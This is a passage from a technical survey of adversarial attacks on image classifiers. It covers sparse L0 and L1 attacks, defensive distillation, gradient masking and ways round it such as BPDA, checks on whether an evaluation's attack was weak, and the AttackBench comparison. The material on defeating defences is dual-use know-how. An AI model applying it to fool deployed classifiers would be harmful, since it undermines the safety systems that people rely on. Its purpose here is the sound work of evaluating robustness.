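Like DeepFool, FAB needs a gradient for every class, so for datasets with many classes Croce and Hein use a targeted version that approximates the boundary with one chosen class at a time. Any wrong label still counts as a success.

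### The attacks under equal conditions

The attacks' own inventors made these comparisons, using different settings and amounts of computation. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks with their default settings and at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They shortened the Carlini–Wagner runs to fit this limit. For attacks that use a fixed perturbation budget, they searched for the smallest budget that worked.

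Their score is based on the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget. They build a reference curve from the closest adversarial example that any attack found for each image, then measure the area between that curve and the clean accuracy. An attack's score is the share of this area that its own curve covers, so 100% means that it matched the best known distance on every image.

DDN had the highest L2 score on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it scored 92.9%, tied with APGD, and FMN scored 90.8%. Under L∞, APGD with a targeted loss scored highest on both datasets, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10. A fixed-budget attack that searches over ε can therefore measure distances as well as a dedicated minimum-norm attack.

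DeepFool was among the five worst attacks on CIFAR-10 under both norms. Its two L2 implementations scored 40.6% and 32.3%. These scores are consistent with its design, which stops at the first adversarial example instead of improving on it. DeepFool was also fast. Its better implementation took 21 seconds, compared with 278 for DDN.

The choice of software could matter more than the choice of attack. On ImageNet under L2, APGD scored 95.9% in one library and 36.2% in the original code. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the library used the DLR loss by default, while the original code used cross-entropy.

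### Choosing a minimum-norm attack

A minimum-norm attack is the right choice when the distance itself matters or when no single budget is obviously correct. One run covers every budget, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each.

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool to measure the distance to the decision boundary after every pass through the training data on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The average distance jumped after the first pass and then fell, even while the test error was still decreasing. Adversarial training greatly reduced the decline in distance.

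The exact distances in such a study depend on the attack. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out that any adversarial example gives only an upper bound on the true minimum. Rony and colleagues found that DeepFool's bound can be especially loose on adversarially trained networks, so part of the difference between the two kinds of training could come from the attack. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest distance for each image tightens the bound. None of the attacks that Cinà and colleagues tested scored 100% alone, so even the best of them can miss smaller perturbations that others find.

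A minimum-norm attack is a poor choice when the adversarial image must stay misclassified after further handling. The search ends as close to the boundary as it can, so the wrong class scores only slightly higher than the correct one. Rounding the pixels, adding a little noise or using a slightly different network can restore the correct label. An attacker who needs a larger gap can raise κ in the Carlini–Wagner attack, or run a fixed-budget attack that keeps lowering the correct class's logit margin until it has used the whole budget.

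## Changing only a few pixels

An L0 attack limits how many pixels change but lets each changed pixel take any value in the pixel range. In the three-pixel example, changing one pixel is enough. Darkening *a* by 20 levels lowers the score from 38 to −2 and changes the label. Darkening it by 19 lowers the score only to 0, the boundary, where the label is still correct. Changing only *b* or only *c* would also work, but *b* would have to be brightened by 39 levels or *c* darkened by 77.

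| Norm the attack limits | Change to (a, b, c), in levels | Pixels changed | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | (−20, 0, 0) | 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| L2 (DeepFool) | (−14.8, +7.4, −3.7) | 3 | 25.8 | 16.9 | 14.8 |
| L∞ (FGSM) | (−11, +11, −11) | 3 | 33 | 19.1 | 11 |

The one-pixel change leaves two thirds of the image unchanged, but it alters the remaining pixel nearly twice as much as FGSM alters any pixel. Real L0 attacks often turn pixels fully black or white, which makes the individual changes easy to see. Carlini and Wagner found their L0 changes to MNIST digits noticeable, while almost none of their L2 changes were.

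### Why the count gives no direction

Changing a pixel by any amount adds 1 to the number of changed pixels, so the derivative of this count with respect to the pixel's value is zero everywhere except at the original value, where it doesn't exist. The derivative therefore gives an optimiser no information about which pixels to restore. Trying every combination is also infeasible, since a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and about 5 × 10⁴¹ different sets of 20. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) point out in *σ-zero* that finding the smallest set is NP-hard.

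The gradient of the loss describes the effect of small changes to a pixel, but L0 attacks make large ones. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) bounds the resulting error. If the gradient at one pixel changes at a rate of at most λ, the predicted effect of changing that pixel can be wrong by up to λC/2, where C is the number of colour channels. In the linear three-pixel classifier, λ is zero and the prediction is exact. On nine CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of changing one more pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On five ImageNet networks it was between −0.21 and 0.04, so the predicted size of the effect was practically useless there.

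### Budgets in pixels and in colour values

Changing *k* pixels of a colour image alters between *k* and 3*k* colour values, so an L0 budget must specify whether it counts pixels or colour values. Cinà and colleagues count colour values and report success rates at 24, 50 and 100 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. With 24 values, an attacker could recolour eight pixels completely or change one colour value in each of 24 pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts pixels, and its ImageNet budgets include 50 pixels, about 0.1% of a 224×224 image.

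*USAD* (2026), a study of detectors, used budgets of 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels. Two of its statistical detectors had a 100% detection rate in nearly every setting, so they could detect the attack even though it changed few pixels. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adds a third unit, groups of adjacent pixels, and uses one smoothed count for all three. Papers on minimum-norm attacks usually report the mean or median number of changes.

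### JSMA: adding pixels two at a time

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). This targeted attack starts with the unmodified image and changes the most promising pair of pixels at each step. It finds each pair using the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class's output with respect to every pixel. For an MNIST digit, the table has 10 × 784 entries. Papernot and colleagues used the logits as the outputs because the softmax makes the derivatives extreme.

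For a target class t and a pair of pixels p and q, the attack adds up two sets of derivatives:

α = ∂z_t/∂x_p + ∂z_t/∂x_q

β = Σ_{j≠t} (∂z_j/∂x_p + ∂z_j/∂x_q)

Brightening both pixels raises the target's logit if α is positive, and lowers the sum of the other logits if β is negative. The saliency score is −αβ when both conditions hold, and zero otherwise.

JSMA scores pairs of pixels because few single pixels both raise the target class and lower the other classes combined. Suppose the first pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes combined, while the second has −0.5 for the target and −6 for the others. The first pixel fails because it also raises the other classes, and the second fails because it lowers the target. Adding their derivatives gives α = 4.5 for the target and β = −5.9 for the other classes, so the pair meets both conditions and its score is α|β|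 = 26.55.

The attack sets the best pair of pixels to white, permanently removes both from the search, and computes the Jacobian again. It stops when the classifier outputs the target label, when it reaches a limit on the number of changed pixels, or when no pixels are left to search.

Papernot and colleagues ran JSMA on 30,000 MNIST digits against a small convolutional network called LeNet, targeting each of the nine wrong labels for every digit. The attack could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, and it produced the target label in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts. Successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. A version that turns pixels black succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts.

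They chose this cap because higher ones barely raised the success rate. In a separate experiment on human perception, participants correctly named 95.3% of unaltered digits and about 90% of digits with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed. Accuracy fell to 71% when more pixels were changed. People could still read most of the altered digits, but they may have noticed the white dots.

Carlini and Wagner criticized the saliency score for treating all logits as equally important. If brightening a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 but the least likely class's logit by 15, JSMA may reject the pixel, even though the least likely class has no chance of becoming the prediction. Relying on these sums fails completely on the three-pixel classifier, where the target's logit is constant, so α is always zero and JSMA never changes a pixel.

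The number of pairs to search also grows with the square of the image size. An MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels. The ImageNet network that Carlini and Wagner attacked takes 299×299 colour images, whose 268,203 values form about 36 billion pairs, and JSMA would have to score them at every step. Scoring single values instead sharply reduced the success rate, so Carlini and Wagner recorded JSMA as failing on every ImageNet image.

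### Carlini and Wagner: removing pixels one at a time

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack starts with every pixel free to change. It runs their L2 attack, finds the pixel that contributes least to the result, and freezes that pixel at its original value. It repeats these steps on the remaining pixels until the L2 attack can no longer reach the target, then returns the last successful perturbation.

The contribution of pixel i is the size of gᵢδᵢ, where δᵢ is the pixel's change and gᵢ is the derivative of the attack's loss with respect to that pixel at the adversarial image. (The published rule freezes the pixel with the smallest signed product. Useful changes have negative products, so this rule would freeze the most useful pixel first.) The derivative matters because a large change may have little effect. When Carlini and Wagner ignored the derivative and froze the pixel with the smallest change,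 the attack needed to change 1.5 times as many pixels.

In the three-pixel example, the first L2 perturbation changes *a*, *b* and *c* by about −14.5, +7.2 and −3.6, which lowers the score by 29.0, 7.2 and 1.8. The attack freezes *c*, which lowers it least. The next perturbation is (−15.2, +7.6, 0), which lowers the score by 30.4 and 7.6, so the attack freezes *b*. The last run changes only *a*, by the 19 levels needed to reach the boundary. Crossing it in whole levels takes one more.

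Starting each run from the previous solution saves much of the work, since freezing one more pixel usually changes the solution little. The constant c doubles until the L2 attack succeeds, as in the L∞ version. The L0 attack took two to ten times as long as an optimised JSMA, but changed far fewer pixels. These are average numbers of changes:

| Images and target | Carlini–Wagner L0 | JSMA, logits | JSMA, probabilities |
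|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random target | 16 | 56 | 45 |
| MNIST, hardest target | 33 | 180 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, random target | 13 | 58 | 110 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest target | 24 | 150 | 240 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 48 | failed | failed |
| ImageNet, random target | 410 | failed | failed |
| ImageNet, hardest of 100 targets | 5,200 | failed | failed |

The Carlini–Wagner attack always succeeded, and even for its hardest ImageNet targets it changed only about 6% of the 89,401 pixels. It may not find the smallest possible set of pixels, because a pixel that looks unimportant early on might have been useful later.

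### EAD: sparsity from an L1 penalty

An attack can also change only a few pixels without explicitly choosing them, by penalising the L1 norm of the perturbation. The squared L2 penalty has almost no slope near zero, so it barely discourages small changes to many pixels. The L1 penalty has the same slope at every distance from zero, so a pixel changes only if changing it lowers the loss fast enough to outweigh the penalty. In the three-pixel example, the perturbation needed to reach the boundary has an L1 norm of 19 levels if the attacker changes only *a*, compared with 25.3 for the best L2 perturbation.

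Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, combined the two penalties, a mixture that statisticians call the elastic net:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², subject to 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

Here f is Carlini and Wagner's logit-based loss, and setting β = 0 gives their L2 attack. Measured in levels, the best perturbation that reaches the three-pixel boundary changes with β as follows:

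| β | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14.5 | +7.2 | −3.6 |
| 20 | −17.2 | +3.6 | 0 |
| 38 or more | −19 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary gradient step rarely reduces a pixel's change to exactly zero. EAD therefore follows each gradient step with a shrinkage step. This step resets any pixel value within β of its original value and moves every other value β closer to its original. With β = 5 levels, a perturbation of (−14.5, +7.2, −3.6) shrinks to (−9.5, +2.2, 0). The next gradient step then lowers the loss again.

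Carlini and Wagner's tanh substitution, which keeps pixels in range, does not work well with this penalty. On the easiest MNIST targets, raising β from 0 to 0.01 lowered the average L1 norm only from 13.9 to 13.0 with the substitution, but from 14.0 to 7.3 with the shrinkage step.

Chen and colleagues compared EAD with the L2 attack on random targets. They used β = 0.001 and kept the successful image with the smallest L1 norm. Both attacks always succeeded, with these average distances on the 0-to-1 scale:

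| Dataset | Attack | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner L2 | 22.5 | 1.97 | 0.51 |
| MNIST | EAD | 14.1 | 2.21 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner L2 | 13.6 | 0.39 | 0.044 |
| CIFAR-10 | EAD | 6.1 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner L2 | 232 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| ImageNet | EAD | 40.9 | 1.60 | 0.29 |

On ImageNet, EAD cut the total change by more than four fifths but made the largest single change about ten times as big. The three-pixel example shows the same trade-off on a small scale.

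L1 attacks can have fixed budgets too. *USAD* used L1-APGD, a version of Auto-PGD, with budgets of 10, 20 and 30. An L1 budget encourages sparse changes but doesn't require them. With a budget of 10 on a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker can change ten colour values from their minimum to their maximum, or change all 3,072 by less than one level.

### σ-zero: a smooth version of the count

σ-zero replaces the count itself with a function that has a usable gradient:

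smooth count = Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

Each term is 0 for an unchanged value and approaches 1 as the change grows. A change of about eight levels counts as one half. In the three-pixel example, the single change of 20 levels has a smooth count of 0.86, while FGSM's three changes of 11 levels have a total of 1.95.

The attack divides this count by n, the number of values, adds a loss based on the logit margin, and minimises the sum. This loss is at least 1 while the image is classified correctly and 0 once it is misclassified. The attack therefore focuses first on changing the label and then on reducing the number of changed values, without searching for a constant like Carlini and Wagner's c.

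The smooth count has almost no slope near zero, so it leaves many tiny changes in place. σ-zero removes them with a threshold τ. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient and scale it so that its largest entry is 1 or −1.
2. Take a step downhill and clip the image to the pixel range.
3. Reset every change smaller than τ to zero.
4. Raise τ slightly if the label is now wrong, and lower it slightly otherwise.

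The step size starts at 1, the full pixel range, and the threshold τ starts at 0.3. The step size and the adjustments to τ both shrink during the run. On the three-pixel classifier, the first step turns *a* black and *b* white and darkens *c* by a quarter of the range. The threshold then resets *c*, leaving two changed pixels after one iteration.

On two CIFAR-10 networks, the full attack changed medians of 32 and 20 colour values. Without the threshold, it changed more than 3,000 of the 3,072 values in each image. Adapting the threshold brought little benefit in these results, although Cinà and colleagues describe every component as essential. With the threshold fixed and the gradient scaled as usual, the medians were 32 and 21.

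They compared σ-zero with other minimum-norm attacks, allowing 1,000 iterations each. The table gives the median number of changed values, counting images that the network already misclassifies as zero:

| Network | σ-zero | Brendel–Bethge | FMN | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 16 | 19 | 29 | 49 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks | 11 | 16 | 26 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 attacks | 32 | 34 | 52 | 800 |
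| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-18 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 460 |
| ImageNet, trained against L∞ attacks | 23 | 31 | 58 | 572 |

The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. It came closest to σ-zero, but took 232 seconds per image on the ResNet-18, compared with 1.2 seconds for σ-zero. EAD's high counts show that a perturbation with a small L1 norm can still make many changes. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues also ranked σ-zero first for L0.

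### Attacks with a fixed pixel budget

A fixed-budget attack has to find the best *k* pixels to change and the best values for them. PGD₀ takes a gradient step and then projects by keeping only *k* changed pixels. Croce and Hein's *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports that PGD₀ was the strongest attack tested on MNIST for budgets of four pixels or more. PGD₀ can still settle on a poor set of pixels, because the projection resets each dropped pixel to its original value, which makes that pixel harder to select again.

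*Sparse-PGD* (2024) separates the choice of which pixels to change from the choice of how to change them. Its attack, sPGD, stores a change for every pixel and a separate score that determines which *k* changes to apply. It updates both with gradients and picks a new set of pixels when progress stalls. *Sparse-RS* (2020) uses no gradients. It swaps some of the chosen pixels for random ones, gives the new pixels random extreme colours, and keeps the swap only if the loss improves.

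Neither sPGD nor Sparse-RS is always the stronger attack. Against an ImageNet transformer, with each attack allowed to change up to 50 pixels per image, sPGD left 30.5% of images correctly classified and Sparse-RS left 40.3%. Against CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist sPGD, sPGD left 75% to 84% correctly classified and Sparse-RS left 35% to 61%. The usual test, sparse-AutoAttack, therefore runs Sparse-RS and two versions of sPGD.

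*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* combines the two ideas in an attack called gradient-guided random search (GRS). GRS uses the gradient to make some pixels more likely to be picked than others, and uses the gradient's sign to set each new pixel's colour. It then computes the true loss and rejects any swap that doesn't improve it. When the attack accepted every swap instead, the share of images still classified correctly was 9 to 29 percentage points higher. In 17 of 18 tests, GRS was stronger than the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble or within one percentage point of it, with less than half of the ensemble's maximum computation.

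σ-zero did much worse in the same comparison, where it and PGD₀ left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images correctly classified as sparse-AutoAttack did on the RobustBench CIFAR-10 networks. Cinà and colleagues had found σ-zero stronger than sPGD and Sparse-RS at nearly all the budgets they tested, but they counted changed colour values and ran 1,000 iterations. The newer comparison counts changed pixels and gives sparse-AutoAttack's members 10,000 iterations. Minimising the number of changed colour values discourages an attack from changing the other two colours of a pixel it has already changed, although a pixel budget doesn't count those extra changes.

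## Checking whether the attack did as well as it could

A single adversarial example proves that a classifier is wrong near a given image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the classifier is right there, because the search may have been poor. Croce and Hein retested published defences and showed that poor searches are common. Evaluators therefore need to test the attack itself before they trust a high robust accuracy.

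### Defensive distillation

Nicolas Papernot and co-authors published defensive distillation, a training method meant to make networks robust, in 2016. According to Carlini and Wagner, it appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

The method divides the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before applying the softmax:

p_c = exp(z_c / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

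A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities, which for one digit might be 80% for a seven and 20% for a one.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, again at the high temperature.
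4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

The change of temperature in the last step stopped the attacks. In theory, the softer labels were supposed to do this by keeping the second network from overfitting, which would remove blind spots where adversarial examples might lie. During training, the second network has to produce logits that fit the labels after division by T, so it learns logits about T times as large as usual. At temperature 1, the logits stay that large. With T = 100, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probabilities of the wrong classes then usually round to zero, and so does the gradient of the cross-entropy loss.

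The three-pixel classifier, whose score of 38 stalled the cross-entropy attack, has the same fault. Dividing the score by ten changes no label, but it raises 1 − p_y to about 0.022. The gradient is then usable, and FGSM succeeds with a budget of 11 levels. The decision boundary was just as close before the division, when the gradient was zero.

Carlini and Wagner examined why older attacks failed on distilled networks. L-BFGS, DeepFool and the version of JSMA that uses probabilities failed because the gradients were zero. L-BFGS works again if the attacker divides the logits by the distillation temperature T or uses an objective based on logits. The version of JSMA that uses logits failed because it weights all logits equally, a drawback that distillation magnifies. FGSM kept failing even after division by T, and they could not explain why.

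Their own three attacks, which use logits, reached the target label every time. These are the average distances for random targets:

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no robustness. That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 and L∞ distances to the adversarial examples rose by about 80%, so distillation may have improved robustness slightly. Even so, an average L∞ change of six pixel levels was enough to make the classifier output a randomly chosen target label.

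The original evaluation also reported that the success rate on MNIST fell as the temperature rose, from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner saw a similar fall when they ran JSMA. With their L2 attack, however, the correlation between temperature and the average distance to the adversarial examples was only −0.05, so raising the temperature had made the old attacks fail more often without moving the adversarial examples further away.

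### How a defence can spoil the gradient

Distillation is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead or stall an attack even though adversarial examples exist nearby. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and circumvented seven. They call masking "obfuscated gradients" when the defence itself deprives attacks of a good gradient, and they describe three forms of it.

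Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defence includes an operation without a useful derivative or because of numerical instability. For example, suppose the three-pixel classifier first rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 16. The grey image stays at (128, 128, 128) with a score of 38. Moving a pixel by one level doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

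An attacker can get around this by running the real classifier forwards but ignoring the rounding when computing derivatives backwards. This recovers the gradient (2, −1, 0.5). With a budget of nine levels, FGSM then produces (119, 137, 119), which the classifier rounds to (112, 144, 112), and the score falls to −18. The rounding hid the gradient but made the classifier easier to attack, since the attack needed 11 levels when the classifier did not round.

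The general method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), replaces the awkward operation with a smooth substitute on the backward pass only. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) recommend it in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* to attackers who face obfuscated gradients.

Defences that randomly change the network or the image on every run produce stochastic gradients, so a single gradient is computed for only one random version of the classifier. The attacker can average many gradients before each step, as Croce and Hein did with 20.

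Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) traces them mainly to defences that run a network repeatedly and feed each output into the next run, which amounts to an extremely deep network. If each of 50 stages halves the gradient, it shrinks to about 10⁻¹⁵ of its original size. The remedy is to shorten the gradient computation, for example by treating the whole loop as a single simple operation.

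### Warning signs and what to do about them

An evaluator can often detect a failing attack from its results, before knowing the cause.

With an unlimited budget, an attack should succeed on every image, because it may replace the picture with any other. In the three-pixel example, the image (0, 255, 0) has a score of −409, so a wrong label is always available. Cinà and colleagues record the success rate at unlimited budget to check whether an attack works properly. In their tests, the version of Auto-PGD in the software library TorchAttacks succeeded on only 5.2% of test images against an undefended CIFAR-10 network. It had made one forward pass and computed no gradients, so the successes were presumably images that the network already misclassified. It performed as well as the other versions when run on one image at a time, which suggests a fault in how it handles batches. When success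 stays below 100%, the evaluator should check the code first, then the loss, and then whether the defence masks its gradients.

An iterative attack should also do at least as well as a one-step attack, since both search the same set of perturbations. In the same test under L∞, FGSM from the same library succeeded on 99.8% of the images. If a one-step attack does better and the code is correct, the steps are probably too large or the loss unsuitable. A smaller step size, more steps or a loss based on logits may help.

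The attack should also return the best point it has found. Some implementations return the last one, which may be worse. Auto-PGD's run on the bent three-pixel classifier changed the label at the third step, but the label changed back at the fourth. An attack that stopped after the fourth step and returned its last point would have counted as a failure.

A black-box attack should never beat the best white-box attack, because a white-box attacker can use a substitute network too. Carlini and Wagner recommend testing every defence with adversarial examples transferred from another network, and their high-confidence examples misled distilled networks. If transferred examples or a random search such as Square Attack do better than the gradient attack, the evaluator should count their successes and then fix the gradient attack, for example by starting it from the transferred examples.

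Another check is to increase the budget. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the true robust accuracy can only stay the same or fall. The same check works across norms. On CIFAR-10, every perturbation within an L∞ budget of 8/255 is also within an L2 budget of 1.74, so an L2 attack with a budget of 2.0 should do at least as well as an L∞ attack at 8/255.

### A claim about reinforcement learning

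Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* that networks trained by reinforcement learning resist gradient attacks. Their method treats each label as an action. The network picks a label, completely at random half the time and otherwise according to its own probabilities, and earns a reward if the label is correct. Zou and colleagues argue that this noisy training leaves the network with small gradients that keep changing direction.

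Their main evidence comes from a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, attacked with 250 steps of PGD at an L2 budget of 7.0. Accuracy under attack was 5.00% after ordinary training and 55.77% after reinforcement learning. The budget is 14 times the customary 0.5 and allows an average change of about 32 levels in every colour value. Almost no undefended network should survive that, and the other results confirm that this one doesn't:

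| Test | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.74% | 88.50% |
| PGD, L2 2.0 | 17.59% | 69.05% |
| PGD, L2 3.5 | 14.26% | 65.52% |
| PGD, L2 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| PGD, L∞ 16/255 | 0.29% | 4.18% |
| Examples made on the ordinary network | 5.81% | 8.29% |

The black-box attack was much stronger than the white-box attack here. Perturbations built on the ordinary network left the reinforcement-learning network with 8.29% accuracy, while PGD on its own gradients left it with 55.77%. The examples built on the reinforcement-learning network were weak, since they left the ordinary network with 48.45% accuracy even though it is easy to fool.

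Every perturbation within an L∞ budget of 16/255 has an L2 norm of at most 3.48, so it also fits within the L2 budgets of 3.5 and 7.0. The L∞ attack at 16/255 left 4.18% of images correctly classified. If both tests used the same trained network, the true robust accuracy at L2 3.5 or 7.0 is therefore at most 4.18%, and the L2 attack missed adversarial examples for at least 61% of the test images at 3.5. It also missed some on the ordinary network, where it left 14.26% of images correctly classified at L2 3.5, while the L∞ attack left only 0.29%.

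The ResNet-18 results are another sign that the attack was weak. With ordinary training and no defence, the network kept 46.08% accuracy at L2 7.0, and a pretrained version kept 67.61%. Zou and colleagues suggest this is because deeper networks learn smoother representations, but a weak attack is the more likely explanation, since Bai and colleagues had lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy to 0.07% with PGD at L∞ 8/255, a far smaller budget.

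Zou and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients. It was about 0.8 on the ordinary network, where the gradients pointed in similar directions, and about −0.2 on the reinforcement-learning network, where many steps partly undid the ones before them. An attack that overshoots behaves this way, and the usual remedy is a shorter step. The small size of the gradients should matter less, because L2 PGD rescales every gradient to the same length.

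They also prove limits on how much the loss can rise and the logit margin can fall along PGD's path. Small gradients and conflicting steps make these limits tighter. The limits apply only to the path PGD took, so they cannot rule out adversarial examples elsewhere in the perturbation budget.

Under L∞, the gap between the networks never exceeded four points. Zou and colleagues explain that taking the sign discards the information that reinforcement learning disrupts. Sign steps still depend on the gradient, however, so the network's gradients were good enough for an attack. AutoAttack also found little difference. Under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, accuracy was 15.42% for the ordinary network and 16.71% for the other. (The budget was 7.0 in an unstated norm, so these figures are not comparable with the PGD results.)

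Zou and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning alone does not remove the adversarial examples and only makes them harder to find. They are right, so the 55.77% is a result for one setting of PGD, not a measure of the network's robustness.

Their results for reinforcement learning combined with adversarial training are more credible, because the advantage persists under stronger attacks. At L∞ 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the combination kept 38.49% accuracy, compared with 25.08% for adversarial training alone. Under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the figures were 36.27% and 24.87%, though on CIFAR-100 adversarial training alone did slightly better. However, the reinforcement-learning networks trained for 2,000 passes through the data and the ordinary ones for 100, so longer training might explain part of the gain.

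### AttackBench

These checks can expose a failing attack, but they don't measure how far a working attack falls short of the best it could do. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to measure this. Its 102 attack implementations came from six software libraries and from the attacks' inventors. They report 815 experiments in total, but the runs they itemise add up to 650.

The CIFAR-10 tests used all 10,000 test images and five networks: one undefended, one with a certified defence, two with different kinds of adversarial training, and one with k-winners-take-all, which masks the network's gradients. The ImageNet tests used 5,000 images, an undefended ResNet-50, and three adversarially trained networks.

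AttackBench put a wrapper around the network that limited the attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes in total, or about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps, and stored the closest adversarial example. After the limit, the wrapper returned the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack could finish without crashing but made no further progress. To find the smallest ε at which a fixed-budget attack succeeded, AttackBench ran ten trials, doubling ε after a failure, halving it after a success, and then narrowing the range.

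The optimality score, which measures each attack against the best known examples, has this formula:

optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A_attack) / (ρ · ε₀ − A_best)

Here ρ is the accuracy on clean images, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best known examples reduce accuracy to zero. A_attack and A_best are the areas under the two curves of robust accuracy against budget, from 0 to ε₀. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0. The final score is the average over the networks.

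Suppose a network classifies three images correctly and the best known distances are 2, 4 and 6 levels, so ε₀ is 6. An attack finds distances of 3, 4 and 9. Its curve is cut off at 6, so the last distance counts as 6. The area under each curve equals the average distance, which is 4.33 for the attack and 4 for the best examples. The score is (6 − 4.33)/(6 − 4), or 83%.

The hardest image strongly influences this score. If the best known distance for the third image were 60 levels instead of 6, and the attack's distance were also 60, the score would be 99%, even though the attack's distance for the first image would still be 50% too large. The scores are therefore better for ranking attacks on the same network than for judging how close any of them is to perfect.

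These were the leaders:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | Auto-PGD, 98.0% |
| L2 | DDN and Auto-PGD, 92.9% | DDN, at least 98.1% |
| L∞ | Auto-PGD with targeted loss, 97.6% | Auto-PGD with targeted loss, 99.2% |

PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the balance between keeping the perturbation small and causing misclassification as it runs. The lead was large only under L0, where FMN came second on CIFAR-10 with 85.3%. Untargeted Auto-PGD was 0.1 points behind the targeted version on CIFAR-10 under L∞.

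Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient, so its size does not determine the step length. None of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size. Momentum and Adam appear in only some of them.

FGSM scored 62.9% on CIFAR-10 under L∞, 37.9% under L2 and 28% under L1, even with a search for its best budget. DeepFool scored 46.8% under L∞, lower than FGSM mainly because it scored 0.9% on the k-winners-take-all network. On the other four networks, DeepFool averaged 58% and FGSM 66%.

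FAB shows the same weakness more clearly. Under L∞, the version in AdvLib, another library, scored between 96.6% and 98.4% on four of the CIFAR-10 networks but 0.6% on k-winners-take-all. It still succeeded on 99.9% of images on that network, but only with very large perturbations. AdvLib's Auto-PGD scored 95.8% on the same network, so another gradient attack could find most of the examples that FAB missed. Full success at unlimited budget is therefore necessary, but it doesn't show that an attack did as well as it could.

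Sheatsley and colleagues give a broader reason not to rely on one ranking. They split known attacks into interchangeable parts (losses, ways of weighting the gradient, norms, random starts, changes of variables and optimisers) and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. Like AttackBench, they compared each attack with the best result that any of the attacks achieved. The ranking depended heavily on the dataset, whether the network had adversarial training, the norm, and the amount of computation considered.

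### The same attack in different software

Two implementations of the same attack can differ greatly in strength. The gap between two versions of Auto-PGD on ImageNet under L2 also appeared under L∞, where AdvLib's version scored 97% and the inventors' original code scored 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues noted that the versions use different default losses, but did not swap the losses to test whether they explain the gap. On CIFAR-10, where the defaults also differed, the two versions scored about 96% and 97.5%, so the difference in loss alone does not always produce such a gap.

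The cause is clearer for Auto-PGD in ART, another library. It scored about 26% on CIFAR-10 under L1, compared with 90.9% for the original. Extra random starts normally strengthen an attack, but ART uses five by default instead of one. Testing each perturbation budget therefore takes more passes, and the attack reaches the pass limit before it has tried smaller budgets.

BIM differed even more. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, its L2 version scored 95.0% in the library Foolbox and 0.7% in ART.

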